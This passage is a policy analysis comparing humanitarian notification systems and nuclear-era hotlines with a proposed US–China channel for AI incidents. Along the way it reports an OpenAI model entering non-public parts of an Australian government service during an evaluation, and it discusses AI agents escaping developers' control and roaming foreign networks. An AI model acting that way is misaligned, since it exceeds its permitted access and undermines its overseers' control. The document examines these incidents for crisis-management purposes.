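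By mid-November, disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026). If so, Beijing was not the only obstacle this time. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. The Chinese account of the meeting, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the memorandum, and neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had been signed.

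## Where the channels failed and what kept some working

If Washington and Beijing sign their memorandum, they will add to a set of channels with a mixed record. The table compares six of them.

| Case | Who shared what with whom | Where the information stopped | Who investigated | What users did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | MSF gave American and Afghan authorities its hospital's coordinates | In a database that the gunship's crew could not readily consult | The American military | MSF asked for an outside inquiry and did not get one |
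| American–Russian line in Syria, from 2015 | Officers told each other about flights, positions and some strikes | At Deir ez-Zor, with a Russian caller who wanted his usual contact | The American military | Both sides kept calling, even when Moscow said it had stopped |
| UN list in Syria, from 2014 | Aid groups sent coordinates through OCHA to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition | Unknown, because Russia never properly explained what it did with them | A UN Board of Inquiry | Some aid groups stopped sharing; Russia left in 2020 |
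| Yemen, from 2015 | Aid groups sent sites and journeys to the Saudi-led coalition, through OCHA or directly | At headquarters, when pilots and field commanders chose targets without checking | The coalition's own team; UN experts without its files | MSF left six hospitals, came back and sent coordinates more often |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Aid groups sent sites and travel plans to the Israeli military | At headquarters, before reaching troops or drone crews | The Israeli military; an Australian adviser in one case | Several groups suspended work, then resumed it |
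| Nuclear powers' lines | Washington and Moscow exchange launch notices; Washington asks Beijing for calls | With Russian diplomats in 1995; with Chinese staff who had no authority to talk | No outsider | Washington and Moscow still exchange launch notices; Beijing cancels meetings during disputes |

In most of these cases the sender provided the information, but it then stalled inside the government or army that received it. Yet much of the work on better notification focuses on sending. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory prototype, for example, gives aid groups an easier form and a tamper-proof blockchain record, but it would not have put the no-strike list aboard the gunship at Kunduz. The aid workers and officials whom Bebbington and colleagues interviewed were highly critical of blockchain proposals for much the same reason.

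The investigators either belonged to the side that had fired or lacked its records. The Australian adviser came closest to having both independence and access.

Most users kept using a channel after it failed them, usually because people still needed aid. Bebbington and colleagues heard that some aid groups in Syria stopped notifying after notified sites were attacked, while others kept notifying but deliberately gave incorrect information. This lends some support to Russia's 2019 complaint about false coordinates. It also suggests a motive, since a clinic whose donors insisted on notification could satisfy them by giving a false location and still hide from the bombers.

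### Four failures that need different cures

At Kunduz, and again with the World Central Kitchen convoy, the army had the right information but the people who fired did not. The fixes are mostly practical, such as loading the list of protected sites onto the aircraft before take-off. Lewis also wants aid groups and armies to track how many messages the army acknowledges and how long it takes, which would show when a headquarters was falling behind. But acknowledgements usually come from a headquarters, as MSF's did before Kunduz, so they don't show whether the information reached the people who fire. An army could check this by phoning drone crews at random and asking which protected sites and convoys are in their area that night.

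Better delivery does not help when people ignore the data, as when coalition pilots in Yemen attacked without checking the no-strike list. Commanders can refuse permission to fire until someone has checked, and punish anyone who skips the check. A log of every location lookup would also let investigators tell whether data was ignored or never arrived, if the army was willing to share it.

Faster and more precise delivery also helps a recipient who wants to bomb hospitals. The only protection against a party willing to misuse the data is to give that party less of it. Chatham House treats the good faith of the warring parties as a condition for setting up a system. In Yemen, aid officials decided against a notification system with the Houthis, partly because they feared the Houthis would abuse notices of aid workers' movements. Instead, they reminded the Houthis of their legal obligations.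 Where the UN does run a system, each aid group can weigh the risk of sharing data with each recipient, as the clinics in Idlib eventually could.

When a live call comes too late, the problem is staffing and authority. MSF called several numbers during the Kunduz attack, but according to Lewis they were not the right contacts. American commanders in Syria came close to a similar failure in 2017. Robert Hamilton, who ran their ground deconfliction cell, recounts in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022) that the Russian commander called at night and threatened to attack the American base at al-Tanf unless the Americans left within 48 hours. The only interpreter was a young airman on night duty in Qatar. The American commander, Stephen Townsend, asked whether the Russian wanted to talk or fight, and the Russian chose to talk. Townsend then set up his own cell, which eventually had four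 interpreters, so that he could have one in the room and mute the phone to consult.

A well-staffed phone line with good interpreters helps only if the side firing wants to avoid a mistake. Later in 2017, Russian officers repeatedly called or emailed Hamilton's cell to say that they were about to strike IS. The Americans replied that their own partners were there. Most of the strikes went ahead, because their real purpose was to stop those partners from advancing.

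The attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy involved several of these failures, and fixing only one of them might not have saved all seven aid workers who were killed.

### Five steps at 95 percent

A simple calculation shows how easily a long chain fails even when nobody in it is careless. The numbers are invented, and serve only as an illustration. Suppose five things must go right: an aid group sends the correct location, the intermediary forwards it, headquarters adds it to the no-strike list, the list reaches the unit, and the unit checks it before firing. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

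0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If each step works 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 59 percent of the time. For the chain to work 95 percent of the time, each step would have to work about 99 percent of the time.

The chain matters only when somebody is about to attack a clinic, so a 77 percent success rate does not mean that aircraft would bomb 23 percent of notified clinics. Removing one of the five steps raises the rate to 81 percent, as if that step had become perfect. This is a good argument for sending notifications straight to the military rather than through diplomats. A separate backup would help even more. An emergency phone line that caught half of the remaining errors would raise the rate from 77 to 89 percent, if its failures were unrelated to those of the chain.

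In practice, heavy fighting overloads everyone at once, so the steps are not independent. Aid workers are sheltering, headquarters has too many messages, and aircrews choose targets in a hurry. Chatham House notes that aid officials have lost touch with armed groups' liaison contacts during especially intense fighting, when notifications matter most.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each step works 99 percent of the time on nine nights out of ten, and 59 percent of the time on the tenth. Each step still averages 95 percent. The whole chain now succeeds about 86 percent of the time, which is better than before, because the failures fall on the same nights. On the tenth night, however, it succeeds only about 7 percent of the time, and armies do much of their firing on nights like that. A headquarters would probably report the average, and a good average could hide a system that hardly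 works in battle.

Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If an aid group sends the wrong coordinates, every later step can work and the crew's check will still show no protected site at the place it is about to hit. The model does not apply to a hostile commander, because he skips the check deliberately rather than by chance.

### What the lasting channels have in common

Explanations of why some channels last often cite narrow scope, routine use and benefit to both sides. Each has some support, but these features are easy to find if we look only at channels that lasted. A fair test also needs channels that had these features and still broke down.

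The evidence that narrow agreements last longer comes largely from notices of missile launches. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum research institute, found that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries lasted, while broad and intrusive ones often failed. The 1988 launch-notice agreement between Washington and Moscow has six short articles, and the study found no reported disruption since it took effect. In 2000 the two governments agreed to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would have shared early-warning data around the clock. The plan stalled over funding, liability, taxes and American missile defence, and the two governments eventually abandoned it.

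The centre's size was only part of the problem, since the dispute over missile defence would have strained a smaller project too. Narrow agreements may also last because they require so little that nobody bothers to end them. The Syria deconfliction line expanded from air safety in 2015 to ground operations in 2017 without collapsing. The European Leadership Network's *The US-Russia military hotline in Europe* (2022) credits the line's practical, step-by-step approach, which fits the record better than narrowness alone.

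The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is the best case for using a channel routinely. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in about a week around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review of the agreement in Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the proper place to raise violations. The American delegation went but declined the lavish outings.

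The meetings changed behaviour on both sides. John Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Incidents continued, however. The Naval Historical Foundation (2018), reviewing a history of the subject, puts the number of reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies at more than 300 since 1972. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* argues that the agreement changed only the form of the rivalry and did not ease tension. The agreement could still have been useful, because rival navies can avoid ramming each other's ships.

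The United States and China copied part of this model in 1998. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, their maritime agreement kept the annual, confidential consultations but left out the system of signals that American and Soviet ships used. Crews therefore got little they could use day to day at sea. Beijing later cancelled meetings under the agreement during political disputes. This supports the claim about routine use, although the agreement also differed in other ways, especially in who signed it.

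Routine use is plainly not enough by itself, as MSF's weekly letters in Yemen and the American test calls to Beijing showed.

Benefit to both sides better explains why some channels kept working. American and Russian pilots over Syria needed each other's warnings every day. In late 2017, officers meeting in Jordan agreed on a dividing line along the Euphrates and sent it to their capitals for approval. Lawyers in Washington delayed it over a few words, and Hamilton never heard what Moscow decided, but both forces generally respected the line anyway. The European Leadership Network also stresses that soldiers did much of the work and kept it separate from political cooperation. That helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because military officers also ran the American–Chinese maritime talks.

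Aid groups have much less to offer an army in return. Russia lost little by leaving the UN's list in Syria, because the list had mostly brought it accusations. The Saudi-led coalition stayed in its system and had a reason to, since American lawmakers were debating whether to keep helping its air war. Chatham House reports that some warring parties boast of how many sites they have on file, whether or not they use the information. A channel can therefore benefit both sides and last for years without protecting many people.

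For that reason, how long a channel lasts is a poor measure of its success, and better evidence is scarce. One aid worker told Grace that without the system in Yemen, "for sure some of our convoys would have been whacked". This is the informed opinion of someone close to the work, but nobody has measured how many strikes the system prevented, if any.

### Whether lists shrink protection

Some aid workers object that a list of protected places encourages armies to treat everywhere else as a legitimate target. After the Saudi-led coalition struck a detention facility in Yemen in 2022, its officials defended the attack on the grounds that neither OCHA's system nor the Red Cross had notified them of the site. The coalition's investigators had used similar reasoning about MSF's cholera centre.

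The lists could also do less visible harm. NRC warns that they shift the work of identifying civilian sites from armies to aid groups. People interviewed by Bebbington and colleagues suspected that some militaries relied on the lists alone instead of gathering their own information. They also feared that outrage over attacks on notified sites drew attention away from attacks on unlisted ones, which put pressure on everyone to join. The research included only a few military participants, so it is much better evidence of what aid workers fear than of what armies do.

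Legally, a hospital has the same protection whether or not it is on the list. NRC recommends writing this into the agreement that sets up each system, along with a statement that participation is voluntary. This would make the coalition's excuse harder to use in public or in court, but it would do little to stop a planner who sees some buildings marked on a map from assuming that the others do not matter.

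Another reply is that an army looking for an excuse will find one without a list, as the Syrian government did when it claimed that terrorists had taken over Idlib's hospitals. This is a fair point about such armies, but the objection also concerns careless ones, and a list can make it easier to be careless.

The most useful response is to keep the lists narrow. In 2024 Chatham House put the Yemen list at more than 28,000 objects, including cement factories. UN staff had at times issued temporary notices for supermarkets and restaurants they were visiting. The longer such a list grows, the more it looks like a complete register of protected places, and the more suspicious a missing school appears. If a list openly covers only aid groups' own premises, a planner has no reason to read anything into a school's absence. Chatham House recommends this approach, mainly because aid groups can vouch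 for buildings they control and because an army may be unable to use tens of thousands of entries.

If the list is narrowed, a bakery or village clinic that drops off it loses whatever practical benefit it had. Lists also stay long because UN officials do not want to have removed a site that someone later bombs. An army could reduce this loss by compiling its own no-strike list, as American staff did. The objection is strong where an army does no such work, but dropping the notifications would leave that army knowing even less.

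No one has measured the effect well in either direction. MSF's *Medical Care in the Crosshairs* (2026) finds that attacks on medical care have not declined since the UN Security Council condemned them in Resolution 2286 in 2016, and that the situation has arguably worsened. Lists spread over the same years, but so did wars in which one side deliberately attacked hospitals. A useful study would compare attacks on unlisted sites before and after a list began, in a war where little else had changed.

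### How far the comparison with AI incidents goes

An aid group asking two armies to spare it is a third party that suffers if its message does not arrive, whereas a government whose AI system has failed would be disclosing its own fault to a rival and may be better off if nobody finds out.

The risks of sharing differ too. A hostile army can use a clinic's coordinates to bomb it, while a hostile government can use an incident report to find a weakness or support a public accusation. Two great powers also have no obvious neutral intermediary like OCHA. But they have leverage that aid groups lack, because either government can stop reporting if the other does.

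The closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation. They also promised immediate notice of unexplained missile incidents and of interference with their warning systems. France and Britain later signed similar agreements with Moscow, and India and Pakistan signed one with each other in 2007, according to Alberque and colleagues.

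Governments have more reason to report a stray missile than some AI incidents. The missile shows up on radar, so its owner gains by explaining it before the other side guesses. The same reasoning applies to an AI incident the rival can see, such as a drone that crosses a border on its own or an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network. It applies poorly to a failure inside a laboratory or the quiet theft of a model, where staying silent does the government no harm unless someone finds out. Few cyber notices passed through the American nuclear centre, which suggests that governments rarely volunteer such incidents.

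The practical lessons about how a receiving government handles messages also apply to AI incident channels. An AI report could get stuck in a foreign ministry, as Norway's rocket notice did in 1995, or reach a duty officer with no authority to act on it. The experience of aid groups is most relevant to armies that use AI to choose targets, because the people at risk are still third parties who need the army to know where they are.

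## The US–China channel for AI incidents

At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Each government gave AI only a few sentences in its account of the summit. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, the last day of Xi Jinping's state visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day.

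### How the agreement came about

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had last held official talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2026) called that gap remarkable, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents.

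The proposed incident channel came out of trade talks. American and Chinese economic officials discussed it in New York on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, writes that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel, that the talks left out chip export controls, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described that month's exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations.

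The summit nearly ended without any word on the subject. On its last day, researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, noted that it had ended with no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House published its fact sheet hours later. Their claim arguably still holds, since the two governments have published only press statements, not a signed text.

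The two statements differ slightly, according to the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. The White House also wrote of "SI incidents", while the Chinese wrote "AI incidents". This may only reflect Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence", but Bessent has since described the channel as covering serious incidents that involve each country's superintelligence models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). On that reading, if a small image-recognition program steered a drone into the wrong airspace, China might treat it as an AI incident while the US might consider it outside the channel's scope.

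Bessent has supplied most of the detail made public since then. On 10 November he told a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gala in New York that the channel was for rapid warnings (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). The two governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. Bessent expected the Americans to raise checks on models before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which the Chinese summary lists.

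Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article contains nothing new about the incident channel. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange on AI took place. The two leaders are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

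### What neither government has explained

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, it was not publicly known who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) had noted the lack of a reporting threshold the day after the summit, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

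The threshold for reporting is hard to set because AI incidents vary so much. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia is an American ally, so the two governments could treat this as an embarrassing mistake. If the same model had entered a server at a Chinese ministry, the staff there would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and would have had good reason to suspect American spies. The damage might be too small to report, but a channel should handle such a case because of the risk of a misunderstanding.

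A threshold based on damage would therefore miss events whose harm comes from how the other government interprets them. A better test might be whether the other side is likely to see the event and mistake it for a deliberate act. Governments would then report the harmless intrusion but could keep quiet about a serious failure that stayed inside one laboratory.

The lack of agreed steps after a warning matters just as much. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A Chinese official who learns that an American AI agent is out of control in a power company's network needs to know whether to wait, disconnect the network or ask for help, and whether the Americans expect an answer.

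Even a government that wants to report an incident may not know what has happened. Private companies run the leading American models, so the US government can report only what those companies tell it or what its own agencies notice. The two governments have so far described a channel between their capitals, but American warnings may also depend on companies reporting incidents to Washington.

### The Chinese ship

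American forces had another kind of close call in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The military used AI to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military and caused immediate alarm, and the military began planning a response. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN from unnamed sources in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

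An incident channel would have done little to prevent this. A government can warn of an AI failure only after someone notices it, and the officers planning the response believed their report. As at Kunduz, someone first had to suspect that their own side was wrong. The obvious remedies are therefore domestic, such as marking which claims in an intelligence report came from an AI system and requiring a second, independent source before anyone plans an operation based on the report.

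Washington could have used a channel to ask Beijing what was on board. Beijing would presumably have denied the report whether or not it was true, so the answer would not have told the Americans much. In a similar dispute in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and China denied it. The dispute ended only when inspectors searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients.

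Asking would also have been risky, because if the ship really had been carrying nuclear components, the question would have warned its owners that the Americans knew. Officers who believe a report like this have a strong reason to keep quiet until they act, so they are least likely to use a channel when their belief is most dangerous.

The channel would have been far more useful if the Americans had stopped the ship by force and then found ordinary cargo. Washington would have needed to explain quickly that it had relied on a false report from its own software, and to offer some proof. Without a working channel, Beijing would have had to guess whether the Americans were incompetent or had invented a pretext.

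The case probably would not have counted as reportable once the Americans caught the error. Nobody was hurt, and telling Beijing would have revealed how close American forces had come to acting against a Chinese ship. Near misses are easy to hide because they do no harm, but that also makes them valuable to study. The American and Soviet navies discussed theirs at an annual meeting, away from the press, which is probably a better place than an emergency line for a case like this.

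### Proposals for the channel

Researchers had worked on the idea for some time before the two governments adopted it. In 2024, Christian Ruhl, who also suggested the text line on which junior officials could confirm receipt, proposed a hotline for AI incidents as an extension of the crisis lines that nuclear powers already had. A hotline is quick to set up and requires little of either side. But Washington already had two lines to Beijing, and China's leaders had often left them unused during a crisis, so a third line with the same rules would probably often go unused too.

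Between the May and September summits, Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a fuller plan, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The paper identifies four weaknesses in the existing lines: they are slow, the people answering lack technical expertise, the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI, and Beijing has let the lines lapse during political disputes.

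The proposed channel would carry only factual, technical information and would impose no obligations on either side. Under the proposal, an AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The proposal excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines, and attacks that one government blames on the other. The channel would handle shared dangers, such as a system that escapes its developers' control, criminal misuse of a model, or the theft of one.

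This definition keeps the number of messages small, but it depends on whether an event was an attack, which is often what the recipient wants to find out. If Beijing found an American AI agent inside a ministry's server, it would have to decide whether the agent was malfunctioning or spying before it knew whether the channel applied. It would be more practical to let either side use the channel for any event that might be an accident, and leave the question of blame to diplomats. The requirement for a large-scale response would also rule out the Australian case.

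A second IAPS plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, emphasizes meetings more than messages. It proposes a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, routinely share information, set up procedures for incident notices, and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on the military maritime talks that began in 1998, and argue that such dialogues last when the two sides meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and see some value in taking part. The review is the most useful addition, because it would give the two sides a place to discuss near misses like the one involving the Chinese ship. The plan's weak point is its model, since Beijing cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement in 2022.

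A third design would follow the American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose permanent staff exchange written notices in fixed wording. Karson and Koh consider an "AI Risk Reduction Center" of this kind, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main point of contact with AI companies. This design is the best for keeping staff in practice, but the nuclear centres had treaties that produced thousands of routine notices, and no such treaties exist for AI. An AI centre could expect a volume closer to the small number of cyber notices the nuclear centres exchange.

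The channel would need something else for its daily work. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described is one candidate, because the two sides could send each other a new test method or a summary of results every week without admitting to any failure. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts in the relevant agencies to share information and research rather than trade concessions. Limits on releasing models could come later, after the two sides had built some trust. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, also suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even these.

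These plans are largely complementary. A bare hotline could open within weeks, a dialogue could settle the definitions over a few meetings, and a permanent centre would be worth its cost only if there were enough traffic. The danger is that the governments stop after opening the hotline, because that is enough to announce at a summit.

### Civilian or military

The two governments have not named a host for the channel. So far, the US Treasury and China's trade negotiators have conducted the talks, though they are an odd choice to handle emergency warnings about software. Earlier and proposed arrangements put other people in charge.

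| Arrangement | American side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department | China's foreign ministry, with technology and planning agencies in support |
| AI talks, September 2026 | Treasury | China's trade negotiators |
| Karson and Koh's channel | State Department with CAISI | China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator, or the regulator in the lead |
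| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Appointed leads, with military and non-military subgroups | The same structure |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | State Department director, military deputy | Russia's defence ministry |

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies in charge because they think military institutions are especially exposed to political disputes. China's record supports this, since it usually cancels its contacts with the Pentagon first. Civilian agencies also have more of the relevant knowledge. CAISI has agreements to test the leading American companies' models before release, and China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews the security of Chinese models.

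But civilian channels have broken down too. The Geneva talks, which civilians led on both sides, did not survive the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The present talks are tied to an unstable trade relationship. At the September summit the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, leaving its future after that to be discussed in Miami. If the trade talks collapse, an incident channel that belongs to them could stop working over a dispute unrelated to AI, such as one about soybeans.

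The two sides may want different things from a civilian host. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing treated the 2024 talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington approached them as specialised risk management. A government that sees a dialogue as a sign of good relations will be tempted to suspend it when relations are bad, which is when a government that sees it as a safety device will most want it.

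The best argument for involving the armed forces is that they will make the most dangerous decisions. The false report about the ship began and ended inside the American military, and a civilian desk at the State Department might not have heard of it before CNN did. Officers on the receiving side who see something alarming on a screen need an explanation within minutes. A warning sent to China's foreign ministry could stall there, as Norway's rocket notice did in Russia's, because China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, not to the foreign ministry.

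Godek and Elmgren propose using both military and non-military channels. Non-military subgroups would deal with incidents such as a runaway agent or a stolen model, and the existing defence lines would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships. This divides incidents by expertise, but some would belong to both groups, such as a military AI agent breaking into a civilian hospital's network. A caller in a hurry should not have to work out which group to ring.

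The nuclear centres offer a workable compromise. A diplomat runs the American one, and a serving officer is second in command. An AI channel could have a civilian host and, on every shift, a military officer who can reach the operations centres directly. Both desks would have to accept any urgent message and pass it on. The civilian host would partly insulate the channel from disputes over Taiwan, and the officer would keep warnings from waiting until morning, as they do in some other offices.

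Separately, the two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to China's defence ministry in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). They also agreed to advance practical measures to reduce risk, according to the American summary carried by Newsroom America (2026). Neither summary mentions AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in a report carried by ABC News that he read the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability more durable. That will depend on whether working-level officials are allowed to keep meeting after the next dispute.

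### When "it was an accident" is believable

A message can arrive quickly through a channel and still persuade no one. The example below uses invented numbers to show what makes a message persuasive.

Suppose an American AI agent has damaged a Chinese computer network, and Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that it was an accident and a 70 percent chance that it was deliberate. Washington then sends a notice over the channel saying that it was an accident. How much should the officials believe the notice?

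How much a malfunction notice should change officials' minds depends on how often each kind of sender would send one. Suppose a government whose system really had malfunctioned would send one 90 percent of the time, and a deliberate attacker would send one 60 percent of the time to delay retaliation. If 30 of 100 such incidents were accidents and 70 were attacks, officials would receive 27 true notices and 42 false ones. A notice should therefore raise their belief that the incident was an accident from 30 to 39 percent (27 of 69), but they should still think an attack is more likely.

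Now suppose the two governments have agreed that a notice counts only if it comes with certain evidence, and that an attacker would supply this evidence only 10 percent of the time. The 70 attacks now produce 7 valid notices instead of 42. The accidents still produce 27, so 27 of 34 notices are true and belief rises to 79 percent. In general, with p as the starting belief in an accident, h as the chance that an honest government sends a notice and d as the chance that an attacker does:

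belief after a notice = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × d)

The honest government behaves the same way in both cases, but its notice is more convincing in the second because it is harder for a liar to send. A notice tips the officials towards believing in an accident only if the attacker would send one less than about 39 percent of the time.

The same method also shows how officials should read silence, which matters just as much in practice.

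| Situation | Starting belief in an accident | Honest government sends notice | Attacker sends notice | Belief after a notice | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any notice counts | 30% | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Notice must include evidence | 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Evidence required, but honest governments often miss their own incidents | 30% | 40% | 10% | 63% | 22% |
| Evidence required, after a hostile year | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |

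Once a channel exists and officials expect honest governments to use it, they will take silence as a sign of guilt. In the second row, a government that says nothing is therefore nearly certain to be blamed. That is reasonable if the government knew about its own incident, but dangerous if it was as unaware as the American officers who didn't know their report about the ship was false. The third row is probably more realistic for AI, because the developers of a misbehaving system may be the last to notice. The two sides should therefore agree that the victim can start the conversation with a question, and that the other government gets a set time to investigate before anyone treats its silence as an answer.

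The last row shows how much the wider relationship matters. With the same evidence and procedures, officials who start with a belief of 10 percent reach only 50 percent. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent talked of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, so American officials may well start from a low figure.

A government whose AI agent has escaped can most convincingly show that it is not attacking by sending information that helps the victim stop the damage. The government can list the network addresses the agent is using, the accounts it has taken over and the way to shut it out. The victim can check each of these against its own records within the hour, and an attacker who sent the same list would be ending its own operation. A notice is also much more credible if it arrives before the victim has detected anything than if it arrives after the victim has complained.

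Neither test is perfect. A spy agency that has finished its work loses nothing by handing over the addresses and blaming a laboratory's runaway software. Theft or physical damage may be over in seconds, leaving nothing to stop. In such cases the evidence would have to come from records of what the system did and who instructed it, which the accused government holds.

### Building on the earlier cases

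The calculation assumes that the notice reaches someone who can use it, which was often not so in the earlier cases.

Each side needs a duty officer at all hours, and the other side should know which post to call. At Deir ez-Zor, the Russian callers held back their warning until they could reach their usual contact. A list of named people would risk the same delay, so the agreement should name a post and require whoever is on shift to take urgent messages. The Chinese staff who answered the American test calls were friendly but could do nothing else, so the duty officer also needs advance permission to take a few steps, such as confirming receipt and alerting the network's defenders.

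Tests should therefore check more than the connection. The nuclear centres' frequent test messages take little effort and are worth copying. Once a month, one side could also send a mock incident and ask the other to report who ended up reading it and how long it took to reach them. Such a drill would have shown Washington years ago that its messages to Beijing stopped at the switchboard. China might refuse, since the drill would reveal how its bureaucracy works, but it would be useful to learn of that refusal before a crisis.

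Both sides have to agree on what an acknowledgement means. In Yemen, MSF and the Saudi-led coalition never agreed on what the coalition's replies about the cholera centre had meant. An AI channel could use separate replies for "received", "passed to the agency responsible" and "we are acting on this", each with its own deadline. The first reply would not commit anyone to anything, so a junior Chinese official could send it before the leadership settles on a position. Ruhl's text line would be most useful for this kind of reply.

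The notices should follow a standard form, as the nuclear centres' do. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on existing classifications of AI incidents, including the OECD's common reporting framework. Those schemes mostly serve researchers studying harm after the event. An emergency form would need less about the kind of harm and more of what the recipient needs to know to act in the next hour: which networks the system has reached, whether it is still running, how to block it, and when the sender first noticed the incident. The sender could leave the cause blank and fill it in days later.

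The channel also needs a record that neither side can alter. A shared log of times and messages would easily settle disputes like the one over Israel's warning to Russia before the loss of the Il-20. The AI system's own records are more sensitive, and no government will hand them to a rival right after an incident. It could instead send a digital fingerprint of them, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone edits them. If an inquiry or a summit later calls for the records, the other side can check that they match the fingerprint. A match proves only that nobody changed the files after the government sent the fingerprint. They could have been falsified before then, so the sooner the government sends it, the better.

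Finally, the agreement should include a promise not to suspend the channel in protest. Nobody could enforce it. Beijing could ignore it as easily as it cancelled the maritime talks, and the channel Karson and Koh propose is voluntary anyway. But a written promise would make suspension a breach of the agreement, whereas today it is an ordinary way to show anger. The promise would be easier to keep if the channel had no ministers to withdraw or annual ceremony to cancel. Karson and Koh also want renewal provisions as a sign of commitment. These carry some risk, because each renewal date gives either side a chance to ask for something in return.

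### What a notice gives away

Officials on both sides will have good reasons not to report an incident. A notice that an agent has escaped reveals that the sender's laboratory has a system capable of escaping. It may also reveal which software flaw the agent used and how long the laboratory took to notice. A hostile recipient could use the flaw before anyone repaired it. The aid groups in Syria faced the same choice when they decided whether to share a hidden clinic's coordinates. In both cases, whether to share depends on how much the recipient could have found out anyway. If the agent is already inside a Chinese network, Chinese engineers will see most of what it does, so a notice describing its behaviour there reveals little.

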